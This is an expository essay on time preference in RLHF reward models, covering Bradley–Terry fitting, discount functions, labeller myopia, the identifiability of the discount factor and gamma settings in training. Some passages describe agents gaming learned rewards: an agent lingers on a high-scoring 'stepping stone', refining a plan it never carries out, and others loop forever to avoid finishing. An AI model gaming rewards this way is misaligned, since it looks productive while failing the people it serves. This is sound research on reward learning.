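# Do reward models discount the future? Time preference in the reward models used to train language agents

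## What a reward model scores and what it means to discount

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, an estimate of how good people would judge the reply to be. Developers build one by showing people pairs of replies, recording which reply each person thinks is better, and fitting the network to those choices. They then train a language model to write replies that get high numbers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Discounting, an idea from economics, means giving a benefit or a harm less weight because it comes later. If reward models discount, the assistants trained on them will tend to favour help that benefits people now over help that benefits them next month.

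Suppose a programmer asks for help with a nightly billing job that keeps crashing. One reply offers a three-line patch that catches the error, so that the job finishes tonight. Another traces the crash to badly stored dates and proposes a database repair that would take an afternoon. The repair would also prevent a failure next month, in which the job would finish but skip some invoices without warning. Which reply a reward model scores higher depends on what people chose when they compared similar replies, and they could reasonably choose either. They might prefer the patch because it is short and anyone can see it work, or the repair if they give enough weight to next month and realise that the job would skip invoices then.

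### From comparisons to scores

The person who picks the better reply is the labeller (in some pipelines another language model does the job). To turn picks into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(A) is the score of reply A, and σ converts the gap between two scores into a probability. If the patch scores 2.0 and the repair 1.2, the gap is 0.8 and the predicted chance that a labeller picks the patch is 0.69. Training adjusts the network to give high probability to the picks labellers made. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which here is 0.37 if the labeller picked the patch and 1.17 if the labeller picked the repair. With enough labels on this one pair, the loss is lowest when the gap equals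 the log-odds of the picks, so if 69 labellers in 100 choose the patch, the gap settles at 0.8. The score is therefore roughly a record of how often people choose one reply over another, whatever their reasons.

Only the difference between two replies' scores is informative, because adding 100 to both leaves every predicted preference the same. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains in economists' terms that comparisons identify differences in reward between replies to the same prompt, but not the level of reward for each prompt. A discount rate therefore can't be inferred from a single score. Estimating one requires several replies to the same prompt, with benefits that arrive at different times.

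The language model being trained, called the policy, writes replies. The reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy toward replies that scored well. To keep the policy from producing gibberish that scores highly, developers subtract a penalty from the score, equal to λ times a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the KL divergence). In Rawat's exact solution to this trade-off, the best policy gives each reply its original probability multiplied by e^(r/λ), where r is the reply's score, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

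In the billing job, with a gap of 0.8 and λ = 0.5, a policy that started out equally likely to write the patch or the repair would end up writing the patch about 83% of the time. With λ = 0.2, it would do so 98% of the time. Real training runs only approximate this optimum, but they shift the policy in the same direction, so a 69% majority among labellers can become a near-certain choice for the policy. Even a slight preference for the present in the scores would therefore be worth finding.

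### Three discount functions

Economists describe the weight on a benefit at delay t with a discount function D(t), where D(0) = 1. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) compares three common forms using example parameters. The last two columns follow from their formulas.

| Form | Formula | Example | Weight after 1 step | Weight after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
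| Exponential | δ^t | δ = 0.944 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Hyperbolic | (1 + at)^(−b/a) | a = 4, b = 1 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 now, βδ^t later | β = 0.7, δ = 0.957 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

The *discount factor* is the number that multiplies value for each further step of delay. In the exponential row, it is 0.944. The *discount rate* is minus the natural logarithm of the discount factor, or about 5.8% per step. Machine-learning researchers write the factor as γ, where γ = 1 means no discounting and γ = 0 means that only the present counts. Paul Samuelson introduced the exponential form in 1937. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) recounts that Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way, and that economists adopted the form anyway because it was so simple.

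The shape of the discount curve matters as well as its steepness. Suppose the patch is worth 10 units today and the repair 13 units in a month, with a month as the step. The repair's present value is 12.3 under the exponential example, which makes it the better choice, but only 8.7 under the quasi-hyperbolic example, which favors the patch. If both options are delayed by a year, both discounters choose the repair, because β now applies to both options and cancels. This reversal by the quasi-hyperbolic discounter is characteristic of *present bias*, extra weight on what is available immediately beyond what a constant rate implies.

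A reward model has an *implicit* discount rate, the rate that would reproduce its scores for replies with benefits at different times. Nobody set this rate, and it may well not be a single number. A reward model could score sensibly when the choice is between a benefit next year and one the year after, but still favor a quick patch whenever it would help tonight.

### Four places where a short view can enter

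If the finished assistant does hand out patches, one possible cause is the labellers' judgment. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026), a position paper, attributes much of the problem to it. Labellers see a single session and choose the better response. The paper argues that their labels therefore overweight emotional relief and smooth conversation at the moment of reading, even when this leads to worse outcomes later. Retention goals and usage-based pricing push the same way, and developers rarely measure longer-run outcomes. Because this argument is based on how developers collect labels, it makes a bias toward the present plausible but doesn't establish its size.

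The reward model's score can also be short-sighted where the labellers were not. Rawat points out that comparisons determine reward differences only over the range of cases in the data, and that scores beyond that range are extrapolations. If labellers mostly saw prompts where the quick fix was the best one, the network may have learned to favour short, confident answers and may do the same on the billing job. Lambert notes that a reward model at best compresses many dimensions of preference into one number, so developers have no separate measure of patience to inspect.

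The score may also be short-sighted because it pools the choices of many labellers into one number. Cohen and colleagues cite a result by the economists Jackson and Yariv that when people differ in patience, any way of combining their utilities that respects unanimous preferences and makes nobody a dictator is present-biased. For example, if one person has a discount factor of 0.99 and another has 0.80, the average of their weights drops by 10.5% over the first step but by only 3% over the eleventh, because by then the impatient person's contribution has mostly faded. A Bradley–Terry fit does not average utilities in quite this way, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. Still, a present-biased reward model would not prove that its labellers are present-biased.

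The developer also sets a discount factor, γ, in the training algorithm. Ordinary reinforcement learning sets γ below 1 to balance near rewards against distant ones. In RLHF, Lambert reports, implementations usually set γ = 1 and treat the whole reply as one action. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) likewise fixes it at 1 in most of its reward learning. This setting doesn't show that the assistant is patient, because γ applies only to steps within the training episode, typically the tokens of one reply. Setting γ = 1 gives rewards at the end of the reply the same weight as rewards at the start, but it doesn't weigh the reply's effects a month later.

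Later consequences don't enter the score because of the horizon cut-off, the point after which nobody sees or scores them. In the standard setup Lambert describes, one prompt and one reply make up a complete episode, so the month-end failure never happens in the training data. A cut-off differs from very steep discounting. Under any of the three discount functions, the repair becomes the better choice if the loss from the skipped invoices grows enough, because a small weight times a large enough harm is still large. Beyond a cut-off, the size of the actual harm makes no difference because the harm is never scored. Next month can affect the score only through the labeller's guess about it, so the accuracy of that guess matters a great deal.

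### Impatience, poor foresight and doubt

Frederick and colleagues distinguish two terms that people often use interchangeably. *Time discounting* covers any reason for caring less about a later consequence, including uncertainty about whether it will happen. *Time preference* covers only the preference for having the same utility sooner, which, unlike the other reasons for discounting, is a fact about what someone values.

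Picture three labellers looking at the billing job, where the skipped invoices would do 10 units of damage next month. An impatient labeller fully expects the damage and gives next month half weight. A doubtful labeller cares about next month as much as today but puts the chance of failure at 50%. A short-sighted labeller cares just as much and has no particular doubts, but forms only a blurry picture of what bad dates do to a billing run and guesses the damage at 5. All three count the harm as 5 units. All three give the same label, and the reward model trains on identical data. (Separating the weight from the forecast formally takes assumptions that a bare label does not supply.)

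The short-sighted case has a worked-out theory. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, give the example of a driver who sees a pothole ahead, takes it for a small one, and hits it hard. Nobody would infer that the driver didn't care about the impact because it lay in the future. In their model a perfectly patient person receives a noisy signal of how good or bad a future event will be, with noise that grows in proportion to the delay, and combines the signal with a prior expectation. The sensible estimate leans on the prior more and more as the event recedes. On average, the signal keeps a weight of

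D(t) = 1/(1 + αt),

where α is the variance of the noise per step divided by the variance of the prior. This is a hyperbolic discount function, and it comes out of someone with no time preference whatever. With α = 0.1, an event ten steps away gets half weight.

An experiment could distinguish true discounting from poor foresight, because discounting shrinks a future harm toward zero, while poor foresight moves the person's estimate of it toward whatever they expect by default. In Gabaix and Laibson's numerical example, the default expectation is +1. With α = 0.1, an event whose true value is −1 looks neutral on average at ten steps and like a gain of about 0.8 at a hundred. No positive discount factor can turn a harm into a benefit, but a labeller who believes that patches mostly turn out fine may credit a harmful patch with a good month to come.

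Mistakes in calculating the effect of a delay can look like impatience. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) asked people to value immediate payments such as $50 "shrunk" twelve times by 4%, which is worth about $30.60. Because nothing was delayed, impatience could not affect the answers. Participants nevertheless undervalued payments with few shrinkings and overvalued those with many, which is the hyperbolic pattern, and fitting the quasi-hyperbolic formula to their answers gave β = 0.85. Researchers would ordinarily take a β that far below 1 as strong evidence of present bias, but here it can only reflect mistakes. Labellers who weigh an afternoon's work against a fault next month face a harder problem than these participants did.

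The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Explaining what the bad dates will do would help the short-sighted labeller, and evidence about how often such failures happen would help the doubtful one. Neither would change the impatient labeller's judgment. A developer who attributes a steep implicit discount rate to human values could therefore preserve a preference that only reflected labellers' lack of information.

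### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have fitted a discount function to a reward model's own scores. The standard tests of reward models would not reveal one either. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark built on counselling dialogues, finds that existing benchmarks mostly cover short contexts or a few turns and leave preferences over long horizons largely unexplored.

The closest thing to a fitted discount curve for a reward model is one fitted to a language model. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had language models choose between $1,000 now and amounts from half to thirty times as much after delays of one to sixty months. A hyperbola closely fitted GPT-4o's choices. But those choices were about money, and the reward model that helped train GPT-4o might give a patch and a repair scores that imply a quite different curve.

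The other evidence is also indirect. Theorems about preference learning bear on whether comparisons can reveal a discount rate even with unlimited data. Training experiments show what happens when someone sets γ deliberately. Researchers have adapted for language models the questionnaires economists use to find a person's indifference point, the later amount that seems exactly as good as a given amount now. Tests of reward-model scores provide more direct evidence. Hindsight feedback, in which the judge first learns how the advice turned out, removes much of the need for foresight and so gives some idea of how much harm the lack of it was doing. Studies of real use compare users' immediate approval with what happens to them afterwards. They can show that the finished assistant favors the short term, but not whether the reward model does.

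## What pairwise preferences can reveal about a discount rate

Even with unlimited comparisons of pairs of replies like the patch and the repair, a developer might not be able to work out the labellers' discount rate. What the labels can reveal depends on what labellers judge when they pick a reply. If they judge only the reply's immediate result, their discount factor doesn't affect the labels. If they also judge its later consequences, the discount factor does affect the labels, but so do their forecasts of those consequences, and more data of the same kind won't separate the two effects.

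### Partial return and regret

Both accounts come from work on games and simulated robots, where labellers compare short clips of behaviour called segments. Each step of a segment brings a reward r, which the developer can't see. Most researchers assume that people go by the *partial return*, the reward collected while the clip lasts:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The probability that a labeller picks segment A over segment B is then σ(G(A) − G(B)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with sums of reward in place of scores. Events after a segment ends don't affect this probability.

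*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people go by *regret*, meaning how far a segment falls short of the best that was possible. Write V*(s) for the total reward someone could still collect from situation s by choosing perfectly from there on. With no discounting and no chance events,

regret = V*(start) − [reward during the segment + V*(end)],

and the chance of picking A is σ(regret(B) − regret(A)). The future enters through V*(end), the value of the situation in which the clip stops.

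The paper illustrates the difference with two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to crash but has not yet lost any reward. In the other, it escapes with a scrape and loses some. A labeller who goes by partial return picks the car that is about to crash. The researchers suspected that real people would not, and they collected preferences from online workers about a delivery vehicle on a grid, which earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than partial return did. So people seem to look past the end of the clip, at least in a game whose rules they have just learned.

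### Why single replies leave γ out

In chat, a segment is normally one step long, consisting of the conversation so far and one reply. The sum G then has a single term, r₀, which does not depend on γ, so every value of γ predicts the same labels. The same paper concludes that γ is not *identifiable* from such preferences, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind could not recover it.

Suppose reply A brings a benefit of 1 now, and reply B brings nothing now but a benefit of 2 on the next turn. If labellers judge by partial return, which counts only the current turn, A beats B by 1 and 73% of them pick A, however patient they are. If they judge by regret, the next turn also counts, with weight γ, so B is worth 2γ and leads A by 2γ − 1. B leads by 0.2 and 55% of labellers pick it if γ is 0.6, but it trails by 0.2 if γ is 0.4.

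Longer segments would make γ identifiable even under partial return. Suppose labellers compared two-turn conversations, and the same pair of turns came first in some comparisons and second in others. Moving the pair to second place would multiply the gap in return by γ, so the ratio of the two gaps would give the discount factor. That factor would apply per turn of conversation, though, whereas the skipped invoices turn up a month after the conversation ends.

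### Setting γ to 0 between turns

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) conclude that the developers of ChatGPT and several similar systems in effect set γ = 0 between turns, because they trained the policy to maximise the score of each reply on its own. The usual setting of γ = 1 applies only within a reply. A conversation is a sequential task, since what the assistant writes now affects what the user asks next, and reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards over a whole task. At γ = 0, the 2 units that B brings next turn are worth nothing. Knox and colleagues call the choice unexplained, and the preference data could not have justified it, because partial-return labels fit every γ equally well.

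This would show that RLHF produces short-sighted assistants if the score recorded only what the reply itself brings, a premise that Knox and colleagues go on to drop. If labellers go by regret, the trained score approximates the *advantage* of a reply, which is its value, including later consequences, minus the value of the best available reply. In the example with γ = 0.6, B has an advantage of 0 and A has −0.2. A policy that picks the higher score therefore picks B without needing to look ahead, because the labellers have already taken later consequences into account.

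The best reply in any situation has an advantage of 0 by definition. If we treat advantages as rewards, the highest total reward possible from any point onward is therefore 0. The future adds γ × 0 to every option, so the reply with the highest immediate score is best whatever γ is. On this reading, training on one reply at a time does not make an assistant short-sighted, because the assistant looks as far ahead as the labellers did, and about as accurately.

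The same theorem implies that labels may not reveal how patient a labeller is. Suppose a second labeller cares nothing about later turns (γ = 0) but enjoys sound advice for its own sake, and that their enjoyment of each reply equals the first labeller's advantage for it. The two have identical regrets, so they give identical labels. Once rewards equal advantages, any γ fits the labels. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves that regret-based preferences are identifiable with γ unknown, but its definition requires only some combination of reward and discount factor that makes the same behaviour best. Comparisons of single replies can meet that standard and still leave the labellers' own γ unknown.

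### When forecasts pass for rewards

V* in the regret formula is the true value of a situation under perfect play. Labellers have only their own estimate of it, which will be worse where they have less expertise. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) describe a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. The person wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left would reappear on the right, near the treasure, and therefore prefers the clip in which the robot goes left. An algorithm that assumes the person judges regret using the true V* will infer that the person sees a large reward at the left edge.

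Their remedy is the *bootstrapped return*, the reward during the segment plus V(end), where V is now the labeller's own forecast. They prove that fitting r and V separately recovers the person's goals even when the person's beliefs are false. Two things limit its use for discount rates. A label on a single reply shows only the sum of r and V, so separating them also requires comparisons of longer stretches. And the theory assumes the person is almost perfectly patient (γ approaches 1), so it can separate goals from beliefs but can't measure impatience.

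A developer might still fit the standard model to labels full of forecasts, then train a policy to maximise the total score over many steps. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that when labellers compare single steps and judge by bootstrapped return, the standard method learns V plus a constant instead of r. They then give an example of the harm this can do. An agent waits in a neutral state, can move on to a stepping stone with a reward of −1 per step, and from there can reach a prize, after which it has to wait again. If the prize is worth 20 and the wait averages 15 steps, repeating the cycle earns 19 every 17 steps, or about 1.1 per step. But the learned score is high on the stepping stone, because people can see that the prize is one move away. An agent that maximises the average learned score therefore stays on the stone and earns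 −1 per step, the worst result available. With a wait of that length, their theorem gives the same outcome for any prize above about 1.08. The equivalent in the billing job would be an agent that gets a good score every turn for refining its plan to repair the database, but never repairs it.

This is consistent with the finding that advantages are safe to add up, because an advantage subtracts the value of the situation the agent started from, and the score that Marklund and colleagues analyse does not. An agent that lingers on the stepping stone gives up the prize, so its advantage is negative at every step. Labels that compare replies to the same prompt can't show which kind of score a reward model has learned, because adding a constant to the score of every reply to that prompt leaves the labels unchanged.

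Choosing the best reply turn by turn avoids the problem because it depends only on differences between replies to the same prompt. Raising γ between turns to make an agent less short-sighted, without changing the reward model, might do harm. Even adding the same constant to every reward can matter when tasks vary in length. In a grid task that gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, raising every reward to +1 leaves partial-return labels on clips of equal length unchanged, but the agent then earns the most by never reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues saw a related effect when they treated learned advantages as rewards in small grid worlds. If a loop back to the agent's starting point had a positive total, the agent tended never to finish. They compared this method with greedy use of the same scores in 1,080 runs, and the results differed in 75. In 73 of those, the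 sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which method did better.

### One gap, many discount rates

Suppose that labels do contain forecasts and that the reward model scores B above A by 0.2. That gap fits γ = 0.6 with a later benefit of 2, γ = 0.3 with a later benefit of 4, or no discounting (γ = 1) with a later benefit of 1.2. All three fit equally well because only the product of γ and the later benefit affects the score, and that product is 1.2 in each case.

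Knowing the benefit would not quite be enough to work out γ, because a Bradley–Terry score also depends on how noisy the labellers are. If their picks are erratic enough that a unit of benefit moves the score by only 0.5, a gap of 0.2 means that 2γ − 1 = 0.4, so γ is 0.7. Without any noise, the developer would learn even less, because the information about size lies in how often labellers disagree. If every labeller picked B, the developer would learn only that 2γ is more than 1. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* illustrates the general point with a gamble that has an even chance of losing 10 or winning some amount. Perfectly consistent partial-return labels rank winning above a safe 0 and the safe 0 above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, although the gamble is worth taking only when the prize is 11.

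The benefit that counts is also the benefit as the labeller sees it. The weight on a consequence at delay t can be written as

w = D(t) × p × n,

where D(t) is the discount function, p is the probability the labeller gives to the consequence, and n is 1 if the labeller noticed it and 0 if not. Averaged over many labellers, n becomes the share who noticed. A weight of 0.6 could be a discount of 0.6 on a consequence that everyone foresaw and believed in. It could also be a mild discount of 0.9, a believed probability of 0.8 and a five-in-six chance of noticing. The labels depend on w times the size of the benefit, so the factors can trade off against one another without changing any prediction. If nobody notices the consequence, w is 0 and it lies beyond the horizon cut-off.

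The product is only approximate when labellers differ. Suppose 60% of perfectly patient labellers notice that B brings a reward of 2 next turn and the other 40% don't. The first group favours B by 1 and the second favours A by 1. Together, 54.6% of labellers pick B, which gives a gap of 0.19 instead of 0.2. A developer who saw a gap of 0.19 would have no reason to suspect two groups.

Impatience and doubt are hard to separate even in theory, because a discount function can be read as a survival probability. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) explains the connection. If a benefit has a constant risk λ per unit of time of being lost, the chance that it survives to time t is e^(−λt), which is exponential discounting. If the person doesn't know λ, and their beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution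 with mean k, the average survival chance is 1/(1 + kt), which is hyperbolic discounting. A perfectly patient labeller with this kind of uncertainty about how quickly technical advice goes stale would therefore discount its later benefits hyperbolically.

Economists met this problem decades ago in models of choices that affect later choices, such as when to replace a machine. Without further restrictions, choice data do not identify the discount factor. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) traces this result to papers from 1994 and 2002 and notes that researchers usually just fix the discount factor at a plausible value. In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions* (2026), one comparison of firms' choices yields only the discount factor multiplied by a change in what the future is worth, the same product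 as in the two replies above.

Economists have found ways to identify a discount factor from choices, but all of them need a particular kind of variation in the data. An *exclusion restriction*, such as a variable that changes future payoffs but not present ones, narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values. A known last period also helps. Choices in that period show what people want now, since there is no future to consider, and choices in the period before it can then show how they weigh the future. Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, proves that changes in behaviour over a finite horizon can identify even present bias, provided the person foresees their own future impatience. Ordinary preference datasets have no such structure unless someone builds it in, for instance by varying the stated delay of an otherwise identical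 benefit.

### Labellers who discount hyperbolically

A developer might care less about the discount rate than about removing its effects, by learning what people value and then training an assistant to pursue it patiently. If people discount hyperbolically, this plan faces a further obstacle, analysed in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025). Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from what people do, not from which of two clips they prefer, but the mathematics is nearly the same. In these models, the probability that a person takes an action rises exponentially with the action's discounted value. For a choice between two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again.

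Hyperbolic discounting can make it unclear what a person is trying to do, because their preferences can change partway through a plan. In Skalse and Abate's example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and enjoying the results at the step after that has a reward of 30. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person wants to join. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they would rather go home. A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan, a *naïve* one buys the membership and then goes home, and a *sophisticated* one foresees this and never joins. Under exponential discounting, the three always behave alike. An observer who sees a hyperbolic discounter skip the gym has to decide which type the person is before inferring how much they value exercise.

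Skalse and Abate prove that, for almost any environment in which episodes must end, the behaviour of such a person fits several reward functions that imply different best actions for a patient agent. This holds even if the observer knows the exact discount function and has unlimited data. The ambiguity arises whenever the person's discount over the first step differs from the constant rate the developer wants to use. For example, a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 gives the next step half weight, so their behaviour alone would not tell the developer what they would want at γ = 0.99. The argument should also apply to labels on single replies if the labels already include a discounted forecast, since those labels contain the same differences in value.

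More varied data can help here too. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count the unknowns for exponential discounters. With 10 situations and 4 actions in each, there are 40 rewards to find, but the observed choice probabilities give only 30 independent numbers. The 10 missing numbers are the values of the situations, and an observer can choose any values for them and still find rewards that fit. If two people have the same rewards but different, known discount factors, their choices together determine the rewards up to a constant, as long as the actions have sufficiently varied effects. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch add that many methods in the field tacitly assume a myopic person, so the γ = 0 assumption is not unique to chat.

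In the running example, suppose one group of labellers has γ = 0.3 and scores B below A by 0.4, and another has γ = 0.6 and scores B above A by 0.2. Subtracting gives 0.3 × (benefit of B) = 0.6, so B brings a benefit of 2 later and A brings 1 now. The method is sensitive to error when the discount factors are close together. A mistake of 0.05 in the difference between the two gaps shifts the estimate for B by 0.17 here, but by 1 if the discount factors are 0.55 and 0.60. The theorem also recovers rewards from known discount factors, so it does not solve the opposite problem of measuring patience.

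Moore and colleagues studied what happens when an app models hyperbolic discounters as exponential ones. The app decides when to nudge simulated people toward a distant goal, such as keeping up physical therapy. They prove that if the app uses γ = 1/(1 + k), it never misses a nudge the person needs. The proof assumes predictable outcomes, no penalties along the way and an app that treats nudges as fully effective. The more traditional conversion, γ = e^(−k), also misses none but produces more unnecessary nudges. For k = 1, the two values are 0.50 and 0.37. In 5,000 simulated trials where the app had to learn how its environment worked, the exponential model with γ = 1/(1 + k) outperformed a hyperbolic one, even though the simulated people were hyperbolic. The hyperbolic model predicted what people valued more accurately, but its errors more often led the app to withhold a nudge that was needed.

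So the wrong discount function can be good enough for deciding when to send a reminder, but it would mislead as a measurement. A person with k = 1 gives a benefit one step away a weight of 0.50 and one ten steps away a weight of 0.09. A researcher who fitted a constant factor to the first weight would report γ = 0.50, while one who fitted it to the second would report γ = 0.79.

### Telling labellers what to judge

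If the meaning of a label depends on whether people judge the clip or its consequences, a developer could try telling them which to judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with the delivery-vehicle game. In the first experiment, 39 people saw each clip's partial return on screen while they chose, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. Nobody told them to use the numbers, but both groups that saw one shifted their choices significantly toward it. A real labelling project could not show people these numbers, because computing them requires the rewards the developer is trying to learn. In the second experiment, the researchers trained groups of ten people to work out either partial return or regret themselves, and this also shifted their choices toward the quantity they had been taught. When the participants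 moved on to a different game, those trained on partial return kept judging by it, but those trained on regret did not. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired them.

The third experiment changed only the question. People in the control group read "Which path do you prefer?", and the other groups read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" With nine people in each group, asking about immediate outcomes produced a small but significant shift toward partial return. Asking about decision-making produced a smaller shift toward regret, which was not significant. That shift may have been small because people in the control groups were already closer to regret than to partial return.

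Getting people to follow an account more closely did not always produce a better reward function. Participants trained on partial return followed it closely, but the reward functions learned from their choices led to good driving less often than those learned from the control group's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return's identifiability problems.

These were small groups judging vehicles on a grid, and the effect on judgments of chat replies could be larger or smaller. But a small effect would be enough to distort an estimated discount rate. If asking about immediate outcomes lowered the share of labellers who pick reply B from 55% to 45%, a researcher who knew that B brings 2 next turn would estimate γ as 0.4 instead of 0.6, even though the labellers were just as patient.

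## The discount factor set in the training algorithm

Labels may not reveal the labellers' discount factor, but developers set the training algorithm's discount factor by hand. Most developers of language models set it to 1, which means no discounting, although a lower value could explain why an assistant seems short-sighted. Researchers who tried lower values mainly changed how many turns or words their models used. None of them tested how a model weighs consequences tonight against consequences next month.

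### Why reinforcement learning discounts

Some tasks never end, and without discounting, their total rewards are infinite. A machine that earns 1 per step forever and one that earns 2 would then have the same infinite total, even though the second is better. With γ = 0.95, the totals are 20 and 40. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers apply reinforcement learning to language models, points out that a reply always ends, so its total reward is finite even without discounting (γ = 1).

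Discounting can also represent the chance that a task stops early, with the discount function giving the probability that the task is still running at each step. If an interaction has a 5% chance of ending after each step, γ = 0.95 is the right setting even for a perfectly patient agent.

A discount factor below 1 also reduces noise in training. The algorithm estimates the value of an early action partly from the rewards that follow it, and those rewards depend on luck and later choices as well. If each of 100 rewards adds the same amount of independent noise, γ = 0.95 cuts the variance of the total by about 90%. But it biases training against actions whose rewards come late, since a reward 50 steps away keeps only 8% of its value. A developer might accept that bias to make training more stable and still care about late rewards as much as early ones.

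### When a constant γ describes what someone wants

None of those reasons concerns anyone's values. Whether γ can also describe a preference depends on what consistent preferences over time look like, and Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, approached this with seven axioms. Four are the standard conditions under which a person's choices among gambles amount to maximising an expected utility. The other three concern sequences of actions. Actions that never come up make no difference, a plan that looks better before the first action still looks better after it, and changes to a plan matter less and less the later they take effect. From these Pitis derives

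U(s, a) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(next situation)],

where U(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s and then following some plan, R is the immediate reward and E is an average over what might happen next. The discount factor Γ depends on the situation and the action. It can even exceed 1 at some steps, where it stretches the differences between possible futures instead of shrinking them, as long as later value fades in the long run.

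Pitis uses the example of someone walking along a cliff forever to show why a constant discount factor might not be enough. The low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50, and the walker can jump down a level but never climb back. Pitis also assigns values to four routes that include jumps, and none of these values looks irrational. But a model with γ = 0.9 that matches the values of the high path and the four routes with jumps makes the low path worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. Every other constant γ below 1 also reverses it.

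A constant γ can still describe the best behaviour. For any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, Pitis proves that exactly one reward function gives every action its true value, assuming the best choices afterwards. The reward is that value minus γ times the value of the situation that follows. Suppose the patch is worth 4 overall and leads to a situation worth 0, while the repair is worth 7 and leads to one worth 10. With γ = 0.9, the matching rewards are 4 for the patch and 7 − 9 = −2 for the repair. With γ = 0, they are 4 and 7. The overall values stay at 4 and 7 in both cases, because with a lower γ the reward itself includes more of the future value. However, a constant γ can rank imperfect plans wrongly, and labellers mostly compare imperfect replies.

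Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, keep the four conditions on gambles and add a single axiom about delay. Take two possible futures, A and B, and a step t that could come before either. The axiom requires that putting t first multiplies the difference in value between A and B by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and may vary from step to step. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when they fit the formula

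u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every step t and every future h.

The factor here comes from the preferences. Someone with γ(t) = 1 doesn't mind which of two equally likely futures is delayed by the step t. Someone with γ(t) = 0.5 is indifferent between two other gambles. The first gives a two-thirds chance of t followed by A and a one-third chance of B at once, and the second swaps A and B. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm for calculating γ from choices like these. If going through a step once is worth 10 and going through it twice in a row is worth 19, then γ for that step is 0.9. Labellers who compare two replies don't normally choose between gambles, so their labels lack the information this algorithm needs.

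The values γ can take depend on the conditions a person's preferences must satisfy. Bowling and colleagues show that if adding the same first step to two futures never changes which one a person prefers, γ(t) can take any value above 0, including values above 1. If preferences must meet a stricter condition, that swapping one first step for another inside a gamble never matters, γ must be exactly 1.

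Both sets of axioms allow a constant γ but don't require it. A constant γ is a defensible description of a goal when every step shrinks the differences between later outcomes by the same proportion, whatever happens in that step. That might suit a machine that earns a payment each month, but it suits a conversation less well, because one message may follow another by ten seconds and the next may arrive three weeks later. Hyperbolic discounters violate both sets of axioms because their preferences can change partway through a plan, as when someone joins a gym and then goes home instead of exercising. So the axioms can help a developer decide what an assistant should pursue, but they don't describe how labellers choose.

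### Tokens, turns and months

Pitis notes that the discount factor depends on the length of a time step, just as annual interest rates are higher than monthly ones. A factor of 0.95 per year is equivalent to about 0.996 per month. If γ = 0.95 per turn were a time preference, and each turn took a minute, a benefit one hour away would keep less than 5% of its value. A developer who chooses 0.95 per turn is very unlikely to intend such steep discounting.

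Language models complicate this further, because developers disagree about what a step is. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), a collection of training environments for language-model agents, describes the options. If each token (a word or piece of a word) is a step, an episode can last thousands of steps, and successful projects have tended to use γ = 1 with a single reward at the end. If a whole reply is a step, an episode with one reply has only one step, so γ has no effect. Many developers who train on longer interactions treat the whole exchange as one step, which in effect fixes γ at 1.

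Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ = 1 and that researchers rarely explore other values. They also explain that when the only reward comes at the end, γ < 1 makes that reward smaller for longer replies. Suppose the patch takes 60 tokens to explain and the repair takes 600. With γ = 0.999 per token, the patch keeps 94% of its score and the repair keeps 55%, so the repair would need a score about 1.7 times as high to match the patch. The penalty comes from the length of the explanation, although it would look like impatience. A repair explained in 60 tokens would be discounted no more than the patch, even though its benefit would still arrive next month.

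With γ = 1, the algorithm doesn't apply even this penalty. If an assistant trained in the usual way neglects next month, the cause is more likely to be the reward model's score or the horizon cut-off at the end of the reply than the discount factor. (Some developers train on several turns with a simulated user, and then the setting between turns starts to matter.)

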